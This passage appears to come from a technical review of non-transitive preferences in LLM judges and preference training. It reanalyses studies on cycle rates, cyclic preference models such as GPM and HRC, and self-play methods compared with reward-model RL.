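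Chatbot Arena has far more votes, but each vote compares two models' answers to a prompt that the voter wrote. Its data can therefore reveal cycles between whole models, but not between three responses to the same prompt. Either kind of cycle can occur without the other. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for essays and a third for mathematics, and voters rank the models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on essays and C, A, B on mathematics. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts, although no single prompt has a cycle. Conversely, cycles on individual prompts can run in different directions and cancel out, leaving no cycle between the models.

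Cycles between models are a problem for leaderboards, but the cycles that matter for preference training are those among responses to the same prompt, because those are the responses it compares.

### LLM judges

LLM judges can compare every pair of responses cheaply, so researchers can directly count the cycles in the judges' preferences. Published rates range from under 1% to 68%, largely because the studies count different things.

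Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They presented each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the four probabilities that the judge assigned to one answer being better. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With ties counted this way, 4.0% to 8.5% of triples were non-transitive for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

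Most of those cases are not cycles. With wins, losses and ties, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, of which 14 are non-transitive but only two are cycles. For example, Xu and colleagues count a triple as non-transitive if A beats B but both tie with C. That can easily happen when a judge can detect a large difference in quality but not two small ones, and a scalar score can still put A above C and C above B. Without the tie band, the rates are much lower:

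| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, early GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

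Under the noise formula, a 2.9% random error rate in the averaged verdicts would be enough to produce even the highest cycle rate here. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate is highest for the three models with similar win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, as expected if close comparisons cause the errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Swapping the order reversed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging its verdicts over both orders therefore often gives a value near 0.5, which counts as a tie. This is why its cycle rate is so high with ties and so low without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the slight preferences remaining after averaging come from other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces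 a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

Position also affects GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. For the three similar models, its preferences in all three comparisons stayed the same when the answers were swapped on 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. Position bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a preference is also more likely to stay the same when one answer is clearly better, and clear differences produce fewer cycles.

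Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on position but also less transitive. The number of instructions with fully consistent preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number with cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking for reasoning left the number with cycles at 23.

Xu and colleagues also compared 20 whole models by averaging over instructions. When they drew one of four calls at random for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. When they used all four calls, two in each order, they found no cycle in any triple.

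Even without cycles, the win rates didn't quite fit a Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small deviations like this change the ranking when the benchmark's fixed opponent changes, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 possible opponents. A Bradley-Terry score is therefore imprecise, but a scalar score can still rank the stronger model higher in every pair.

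### Higher rates from other counts

Tripathi and colleagues report somewhat higher rates for Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses to each prompt. They varied the order of the responses and counted cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. The rate was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Some of these cases may be ties between A and C. If all of them are cycles, random errors in about 12% and 8% of comparisons would account for them. The paper also names HelpSteer2 as a dataset for this experiment but tabulates only the UltraFeedback results.

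In a separate experiment from the same paper, judges compared pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well, and they could declare a tie. Llama-3.3-70B did so only 3.2% of the time, although it gave such responses identical scores 93.2% of the time when it rated them separately. A judge that picks winners at random will form cycles in a quarter of triples of equally good responses, while one that follows a fixed stylistic preference will form none.

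*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) measured how often a set of four responses contains a cycle, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. The rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each set of four contains four triples, so this is roughly 1% to 4% of triples, close to the GPT-4-Turbo rates without ties.

The noise baseline is also higher for four responses than for three. If the true order is A, B, C, D, a single mistake creates a cycle when it reverses A and C, B and D, or A and D. Reversing two neighbours only swaps their places. For a small error rate $e$, the chance of a cycle is therefore about $3e$, and error rates between 1.7% and 2.9% reproduce the whole range that Liu and colleagues report.

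Liu and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, but this relies on an assumption of their noise model, and they acknowledge that responses with different strengths could produce real cycles. Their data show that random error can't account for most of the judges' mistakes. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B identified the better response 85.7% of the time, and 6.7% of sets contained a cycle. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every pair, about 34% of sets would have contained one. Most of the mistakes must therefore be consistent with one another, as they would be if the judge systematically overvalued some feature. Another prompt cut the cycle rate to 2.3%, but accuracy fell to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

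Yu and colleagues report the highest figure, 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. They compared seven models' responses to each AlpacaEval question in pairs. For each pair, they drew an arrow from the loser to the winner, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two responses. They looked for groups of at least three responses in which one can follow arrows from any response to any other, excluding groups in which every pair is tied. The 68% is the share of all responses that belong to such a group.

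A single verdict can make this measure count all seven responses. Suppose the judge ranks them from first to last, except that it prefers the last to the first. One can then follow arrows from any response to any other, so the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same objection to counting cycles in human choices. Among 102 options, reversing one preference can create one cycle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two options are in the ranking.

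A tie has the same effect on the measure. If the verdict between the first and last responses depends on the order in which they are shown, the arrows between them run both ways, and all seven responses count as non-transitive even though no clear preferences form a cycle.

Random judging errors alone can therefore produce a high figure on this measure. If the true ranking is transitive and each of the two verdicts on a pair has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, about 68% of responses would belong to a non-transitive group, the same as the figure for Qwen2.5-Max. Under the same assumptions, only about 0.3% of triples would be cycles in which every preference stays the same when the two responses are shown in the opposite order.

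| Source and judge | What the rate counts | Measured rate | Random error that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Triples that form a cycle | 0.25–2.9% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples that form a cycle | 0.25–2.0% | 0.3–2.0% |
| Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 | Triples where A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C | 7.6–10.8% | 8–12%, if none are ties |
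| Liu and colleagues, several judges | Sets of four with any cycle | 5.0–8.2% | 1.7–2.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | Responses, out of seven, in a non-transitive group | 68% | About 6% |

The error rates in the last column are modest, given that these judges disagree with people far more often than that. Noise could therefore explain each result, but this doesn't establish that it is the cause. Yu and colleagues describe how a judge with several criteria could produce a real cycle. Suppose the judge ranks three responses A > B > C for rigour, B > C > A for richness of content and C > A > B for vividness. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Yu and colleagues didn't test how many of the observed cycles arise this way.

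### Telling real cycles from noise

Taking the majority of several independent votes on each pair helps to separate the possible causes. The table gives the chance that a triple looks cyclic in three situations: a transitive order with a 10% error rate, a real cycle in which two thirds of people hold each preference, and three equally good responses.

| Votes per pair | Transitive, 10% error | Real cycle, two-thirds majorities | Equally good responses |
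|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 63% | 25% |

Collecting more votes removes cycles caused by occasional mistakes and makes real ones clearer. But when two responses are equally good, which one gets the majority stays random however many people vote, so near ties are hard to judge and a researcher also needs to test whether each majority differs from one half. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 50 votes on a pair give an 80% chance of detecting a two-thirds majority. Detecting a 55% majority takes about 600 votes, and all three pairs have to pass the test to establish a cycle.

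Repeating the question is less informative with an LLM judge. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, a second call mostly returns the same verdict, including any mistakes. A cycle that appears on every call may still depend on the order of the responses or the wording of the prompt, so researchers should at least present each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that for GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. Researchers could also vary the prompt and the judge, since a cycle that reflects the responses themselves should still appear after both changes.

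The triangle inequality tests whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the votes, so a violation would be evidence that individuals are inconsistent. A developer deciding whether a scalar reward can match the majorities needs to test weak stochastic transitivity instead. The first advisor's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, yet no scalar reward can match their majorities.

Some psychologists have instead tested whether a predicted cycle occurs more often than its reverse, assuming that noise would produce both equally often. That assumption holds under the Bradley-Terry model, where the two cycles are always equally likely, but not under the simple noise model at the start of this section. With a transitive true order and a 10% error rate, one cycle has a probability of 8.1% and the other 0.9%, so noise alone can produce a strong imbalance.

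A researcher who searches all 1,140 triples of twenty models for cycles will probably find some that look cyclic by chance. Using half of the votes to pick out candidate cycles and the other half to test them avoids counting the same chance results twice.

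## Whether cycles change the trained model

A preference cycle changes a fully trained policy's behaviour only if the cycle includes responses the policy would otherwise choose. In the example from Liu, Long and colleagues, $y_4$ narrowly beats three responses that form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry reward and the unpenalised equilibrium both lead to $y_4$, so the cycle has no effect.

The cycle would matter if its three responses were the best available. Suppose each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives them equal scores, and whichever one the reward-maximising policy produces loses two thirds of its comparisons with the response that beats it. The equilibrium policy mixes all three and wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent. Ignoring the cycle therefore lowers the worst-case win rate by 17 percentage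 points, but the drop would be only 1 point if each response beat the next in 51% of comparisons.

The reward maximiser's overall disadvantage also depends on how many prompts have such a cycle among their best responses. If 3% do, with two-thirds majorities, and the policies are otherwise even, an opponent that exploited every one of these cycles would beat the reward maximiser in 50.5% of all comparisons. The equilibrium policy would only tie with the reward maximiser. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use one fixed opponent, which nobody trained to exploit the model being tested, so they don't measure the protection an equilibrium provides. If a method that represents cycles scores higher on them, the reason may be something else.

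A cycle can also affect training by changing which responses the trainer reinforces, but not every cycle does. SPPO, as Wu and colleagues ran it, trains on the best and worst of five samples. If one sample beats the other four and another loses to the other four, a cycle among the remaining three doesn't change which pair the trainer picks.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version of their general preference model (GPM), each response is an angle $\theta$ on a circle, and the log-odds that people prefer $y_i$ to $y_j$ are

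$$s(y_i, y_j) = c \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $c$ sets how decisive the preferences are. This form is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign, so the probabilities for the two orders always sum to one. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle. With $c = 1$, each beats the next 70% of the time. Larger versions add up several circles, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. With enough circles, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses.

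To test this, the researchers constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, which has ratings of each response on instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how they built their own version of the data. They chose three responses such that A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third, then labelled each pair using only the criterion for that comparison.

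For example, suppose the ratings are:

| Response | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Comparing A with B on honesty, B with C on truthfulness and C with A on helpfulness gives a cycle because the criterion changes between comparisons. None of these labels is anyone's overall preference. Each criterion alone gives an ordinary ranking with a tie, and the three responses have the same average rating.

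On four datasets of this kind, GPM predicted 100% of preferences correctly and Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. A scalar score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the best possible, although Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. They tested the models on the dataset used for training, with different comparison pairs. The experiment therefore shows that GPM can learn cycles when they exist, but it gives no evidence that people's overall preferences contain them.

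### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) of Huang and colleagues adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \underbrace{r(y_i) - r(y_j)}_{s_T,\ \text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{s_C,\ \text{cyclic}}$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the response vectors and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. In theory, the reward is a response's average log-odds against all responses, and the cyclic term is whatever remains.

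The three-response cycle of Munos and colleagues (with $\epsilon = 0.1$) splits into rewards and an even cycle. The log-odds are 0.48 for $y_2$ over $y_1$ and 0.81 for both $y_1$ over $y_3$ and $y_3$ over $y_2$. Averaging gives rewards of 0.11 for $y_1$, −0.11 for $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$. Subtracting the reward gaps leaves log-odds of 0.70 on every pair, so each preference in the remaining cycle has a two-thirds majority.

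Huang and colleagues added the reward because GPM can struggle when one response beats every member of a cycle. GPM can't represent this pattern on a single circle, because the members of a cycle must surround the centre and a response beats only those in the half circle to one side of it. Two circles are enough for some cases. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of circles, there is a cycle that GPM can't represent together with a dominant response. But their proof rules out only one arrangement of the vectors, and the two-circle construction earlier in the same proof represents the same cycle with a dominant response. HRC's advantage is better described as making such patterns easier to learn.

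Their experiment on constructed data supports that description. They added a fourth response that beat the other three on every chosen criterion. Both kinds of model first learned to recognise the fourth response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than a two-circle GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. But a policy trained on these preferences should always give the fourth response, so the cycle among the other three need not affect it, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can also rank the fourth response first.

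### Accuracy on ordinary preference data

Huang and colleagues also trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows their average accuracy across the benchmark's six domains, separately for those built on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, small open models from Google and Meta.

| Model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
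|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, one circle | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two circles | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, one circle | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, two circles | 57.12 | 70.67 |

HRC has the highest score in both columns, but its lead is small and the results have no error bars. Huang and colleagues highlight the Ties domain, where a question has several equally valid answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scores 74.51% there and Bradley-Terry 73.53%. Every score they report for this domain corresponds to a whole number of items out of 102, so HRC's lead is a single item. Inferring the other domains' sizes in the same way gives each overall average a standard error of about 1.2 points. The differences between models are more precise than that because every model was tested on the same items, but Huang and colleagues don't report a paired comparison.

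Their ablations also show differences of this size. Removing the unit-length constraint on the vectors raised the two-circle Llama version of HRC from 70.67 to 71.25, and removing its prompt-dependent weights raised it to 71.04.

In most of the benchmark, the task is to pick one good response from four. A scalar score could do this perfectly, so HRC's lead can't come from representing cycles in the test data. Its extra parameters may help, or its cyclic term may absorb contradictory training labels that would otherwise distort the reward.

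How the baseline is trained can matter more than the kind of model. On the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses, Zhang and colleagues found that GPM beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points with Gemma-2B (82.3 to 74.9). When Huang and colleagues retrained both, the gap between GPM's best score and Bradley-Terry's shrank to 1.2 points (81.0 to 79.8), mostly because the Bradley-Terry model was better.

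### Training policies on cyclic preferences

A better test of whether cycles matter is to train the same policy with the same algorithm and change only the preference model. Even then, SPPO uses little of what GPM can represent, because it averages each response's win rate over the sampled responses. With a Bradley-Terry model, the sample with the highest reward always has the highest average, but with GPM, which sample has the highest average can depend on the others. For example, in a cycle where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C by equal margins, B has the highest average win rate if the policy mostly gives A. As the policy moves towards B, C comes to have the highest win rate.

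Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and with their own variant, general preference optimization (GPO), which uses average log-odds instead of average win rates. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results after the third round:

| Preference model built on | Algorithm | Length-controlled win rate, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled win rate, GPM | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM |
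|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | SPPO | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 |
| Gemma-2B | GPO | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPO | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 |

In every comparison, GPM has a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry but a lower length-controlled one. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates. Training with GPM produced longer answers in all four settings. In the last row, their average length was 3,249, compared with 1,969 for Bradley-Terry. The simplest explanation is that GPM rewarded length more, which has nothing to do with cycles.

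Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. They also tested dynamic self-play preference optimization (DSPPO), a version of SPPO that changes the balance between HRC's two terms from round to round. These are the results after three rounds:

| Preference model built on | Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
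| None (starting model) | None | 29.9 | 33.13 | 8.07 |
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.9 | 40.08 | 8.08 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, SPPO | 42.1 | 40.25 | 7.70 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, SPPO | 43.6 | 43.00 | 8.11 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, DSPPO | 46.8 | 44.75 | 8.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 43.7 | 40.56 | 7.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, SPPO | 41.2 | 41.14 | 7.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, SPPO | 44.6 | 40.62 | 8.21 |
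| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, DSPPO | 44.7 | 41.90 | 7.86 |

With Gemma-2B and SPPO, replacing Bradley-Terry with GPM raises the Arena-Hard score by 1.2 points, and replacing it with HRC raises the score by 2.7. With Llama-3.1-8B, GPM scores 2.5 points lower than Bradley-Terry, and HRC scores 0.9 points higher. A win rate near 45% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. The highest score, 46.8, comes from changing both the preference model and the algorithm.

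Huang and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge affected their results. Three OpenAI models all ranked HRC with DSPPO above GPM with SPPO, and GPM above Bradley-Terry, on AlpacaEval 2. A human annotator agreed with one of these judges on 88% of 500 pairs. These checks support the judge's verdicts on the models' answers, but they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

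### How much weight the cyclic term gets

DSPPO replaces HRC's score in round $t$ with

$$s_t = (1 + k_t)\,s_T + (1 - k_t)\,s_C, \qquad k_t = \lambda/\sqrt{t}$$

Huang and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ for their main results. Over the three rounds, the transitive term's weight then falls from 2 to 1.71 to 1.58, and the cyclic term's weight rises from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42. DSPPO's first round is therefore SPPO with a scalar reward at twice the usual scale, so a reward gap of 1 counts as an 88% preference instead of 73%.

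Comparing DSPPO with SPPO after the first round tests whether the cyclic term changes the trained model, though Huang and colleagues don't discuss this. In that round, all the policies start from the same model, and DSPPO and SPPO use the same HRC, but only SPPO includes the cyclic term.

| Method, first round | Cyclic weight | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B |
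|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | None | 32.9 | 37.35 | 35.2 | 38.85 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 0 | 36.7 | 40.33 | 34.4 | 39.84 |
| HRC, SPPO | 1 | 39.3 | 39.72 | 34.1 | 38.58 |

The column headings give the preference model's base model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. Including the cyclic term helps in one of the four columns and hurts slightly in the other three. With Gemma-2B, HRC's scalar part alone beats the separately trained Bradley-Terry model by 3.8 points on Arena-Hard and 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Much of HRC's advantage is therefore present when the policy is trained without the cyclic term. That part may come from a better scalar reward, the doubled scale or chance.

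Huang and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, using the preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 40.6% with $\lambda = 0$, which gives both terms full weight throughout, and 41.9% with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$, the cyclic term has a negative weight in all three rounds, so training rewards the opposite of every cyclic preference the preference model has learned. The win rate was still 40.2%, compared with 40.6% for Bradley-Terry.

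With $\lambda = -2$, the transitive term has a negative weight in every round. The policy still improved from 33.1% to 37.3%, probably because the cyclic term also ranks responses. That term is purely cyclic only if the response vectors average to zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in a one-circle HRC built on Gemma-2B. They acknowledge that the cyclic term may capture some of the ranking.

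A further experiment reused the preference models built on Gemma-2B to train a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.38% to 48.79% with Bradley-Terry and SPPO, and to 52.20% with HRC and DSPPO. The scalar reward therefore accounts for 10.4 points of the 13.8-point improvement. The remaining 3.4 points could come from HRC's scalar part, its cyclic part or the new schedule, because the experiment didn't include HRC with ordinary SPPO.

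### Removing cycles before training

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) tests the opposite approach with topological consensus rewards (TCR), a method that removes the cycles from an LLM judge's verdicts before training policies on them. Removing the cycles should harm the policy if they carry useful information and help it if they are mostly noise.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and GSPO, a close relative, to train Qwen3-8B. Both used 1,000 prompts from a collection of real user conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Other runs used scores from one to ten for each response, rankings of the whole group, pairwise win rates, or Elo ratings. Each method had five runs with different random seeds.

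Win rates are the closest comparison for TCR, because both methods use pairwise verdicts and TCR removes no verdicts when there is no cycle. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs, and the standard error of each difference calculated from them. WritingBench is a writing test that a judge scores out of ten.

| Benchmark | Policy | Win rate | TCR | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
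| Arena-Hard | 14B | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 8B | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 14B | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 8B | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.46 ± 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 14B | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 7.54 ± 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 8B | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 6.79 ± 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
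| WritingBench | 14B | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| WritingBench | 8B | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.37 ± 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Neither Arena-Hard difference reaches two standard errors. The differences on the first turn of MT-Bench are much larger than the noise, but much of the gap arises because win rates scored poorly. Elo ratings, which keep the cycles, score 7.87 and 7.31 on that turn, only 0.19 and 0.15 below TCR. Liu and colleagues mention significance tests but give no p-values.

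Their other experiments suggest that removing cycles is not enough to improve the policy. Deleting random verdicts from cycles until none remained gave an Arena-Hard score of 51.6 for the 14B policy, the same as leaving the cycles in. Reversing verdicts instead of deleting them gave 51.0. If TCR's advantage is real, it must come from choosing the right verdicts to remove.

Another baseline, HodgeRank, fits scores to all the verdicts by least squares, and the policy trained with it scored 52.5. When a judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so under GRPO they are equivalent to win rates, except possibly in how they treat ties. The policies trained on these two nearly identical rewards still differed by 0.9 points, while TCR leads win rates by 1.3 points.

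Some evidence favours TCR. It beat win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points on Arena-Hard with all four judge prompts that Liu and colleagues tried. The lead was smallest with the prompt that produced the fewest cycles, as one would expect if removing cycles caused the lead. But the standard deviations in that comparison range from 0.7 to 1.5 points, and four prompts are too few to establish the pattern.

To isolate the effect of cycles, researchers could train one HRC and use it for two sets of SPPO runs, one with the cyclic term and one without. The scalar term would need the same scale in both sets, and the vectors would have to average to zero so that the cyclic term contained no ranking. Running several seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would then compare the policies separately on prompts where repeated votes had confirmed a cycle among the best responses,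 against opponents trained to exploit each policy, because the theory predicts a difference under those conditions.

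## Comparisons with reinforcement learning on a reward model

Four studies have compared a policy trained by self-play or a related method with one trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Google researchers and their collaborators ran all four. Three used language models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the fourth used simulated control tasks.

### Summarisation with one run per method

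Munos and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model from Google's T5 family to summarise text. They fitted a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, to the same 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. At its best, the preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test comparisons, and the reward model on about 76%.

The RLHF baseline used a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty, which is simpler than PPO. The researchers tried five penalty strengths for it and four for the game-theoretic methods, then trained every policy for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

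The table gives the win rates of all twelve game-theoretic variants against the RLHF policy. The last column uses the preference model from training instead of PaLM 2, and includes the game's KL penalties.

| Variant | Win rate, PaLM 2 | Score, training preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play ($\alpha = 0$) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.125$ | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 51.9% | 75.2% |
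| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.375$ | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.625$ | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| Nash-MD, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Best response to the initial model ($\alpha = 1$) | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, last policy | 46.8% | 64.0% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, last policy | 32.0% | 53.1% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, averaged policy | 47.7% | 61.7% |
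| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, averaged policy | 51.0% | 67.1% |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, two variants clearly beat RLHF, five clearly lost to it, and the other five were too close to call. The 59.8% win rate is the best of these twelve results, each from a single training run. As $\alpha$ rises in equal steps, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which suggests that a repeat run could differ by several points.

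The choice of judge matters even more. Nine of the twelve variants beat RLHF under the preference model used to train them, but self-play's score falls from 74.1% to 48.9% when PaLM 2 is the judge. Some of that drop may come from the KL penalties, but a policy also tends to score higher under the model it was optimised against.

Munos and colleagues say that their experiment does not aim to show that either approach is superior. The two approaches used different learned models, whose quality affects the outcome, and the researchers did not tune the methods intensively. A 2026 survey repeats the 59.8% figure without this caveat.

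The best-response policy was trained to beat the initial model, yet it scored 93.3% against that model, compared with 98.1% for self-play. The training signal may have run out, because once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, nearly all its responses earn the same reward. An opponent that improves with the policy keeps the comparisons close, which helps whether or not preferences contain cycles. Munos and colleagues suggest instead that the best-response policy may have exploited flaws in the preference model, but this is less likely because a policy that had done so should score high under that preference model.

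Cycles do not seem to have affected the ranking of the policies. PaLM 2's verdicts on all 14 (the twelve variants, RLHF and the initial model) contain no cycle in which every win exceeds the margin of error.

### The same task with more tuning

Seven of the same researchers, with new co-authors, studied summarisation again in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They again trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy with 3-billion-parameter reward and preference models, and used PaLM 2 to judge the summaries. They ran each method with three random seeds and compared every pair of runs on 2,000 articles.

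All five alternatives beat the policy-gradient baseline by a wide margin. The table gives the average win rate over the nine pairings of seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Win rate against reward-model RL |
|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% ± 1.2 |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% ± 0.4 |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% ± 2.0 |
| Online SLiC, a relative of DPO with a hinge loss | 72.8% ± 1.0 |
| Online DPO | 72.7% ± 2.0 |

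The tuning favoured the alternatives. For the baseline, the researchers tried six KL penalties, trained for 10,000 steps and kept the policy that did best against the initial model. For the other methods, they trained for up to 30,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 2,000, and kept the one that did best against the baseline. With five KL penalties, online IPO and online DPO each had 75 candidates. The final comparisons used new articles and new training runs, so the win rates aren't simply due to chance, but the researchers didn't give the baseline the same chance to improve.

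Nash-MD's win rate rose from 59.8% in the first paper to 72.9% in the second, even though it used the same KL penalty and $\alpha$ as the first paper's best variant and the baseline's KL penalty was also unchanged. Longer training and the choice of checkpoint probably account for much of this rise, which is larger than Nash-MD's margin above 50% in the first paper.

Online IPO also probably did not win by reaching an equilibrium. It performed best with a penalty of $\tau = 1$. At the penalised equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi)/\tau)$. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response can then be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as under the initial model. In the first paper, the initial model won only 1% of comparisons against RLHF. If the same was true here, a policy at the equilibrium could win at most about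 3%, yet online IPO won 79%. Unless the training code rescaled the log-probabilities, for instance by averaging them over tokens, the trained policy was very far from the theoretical equilibrium.

### Conversations instead of single responses

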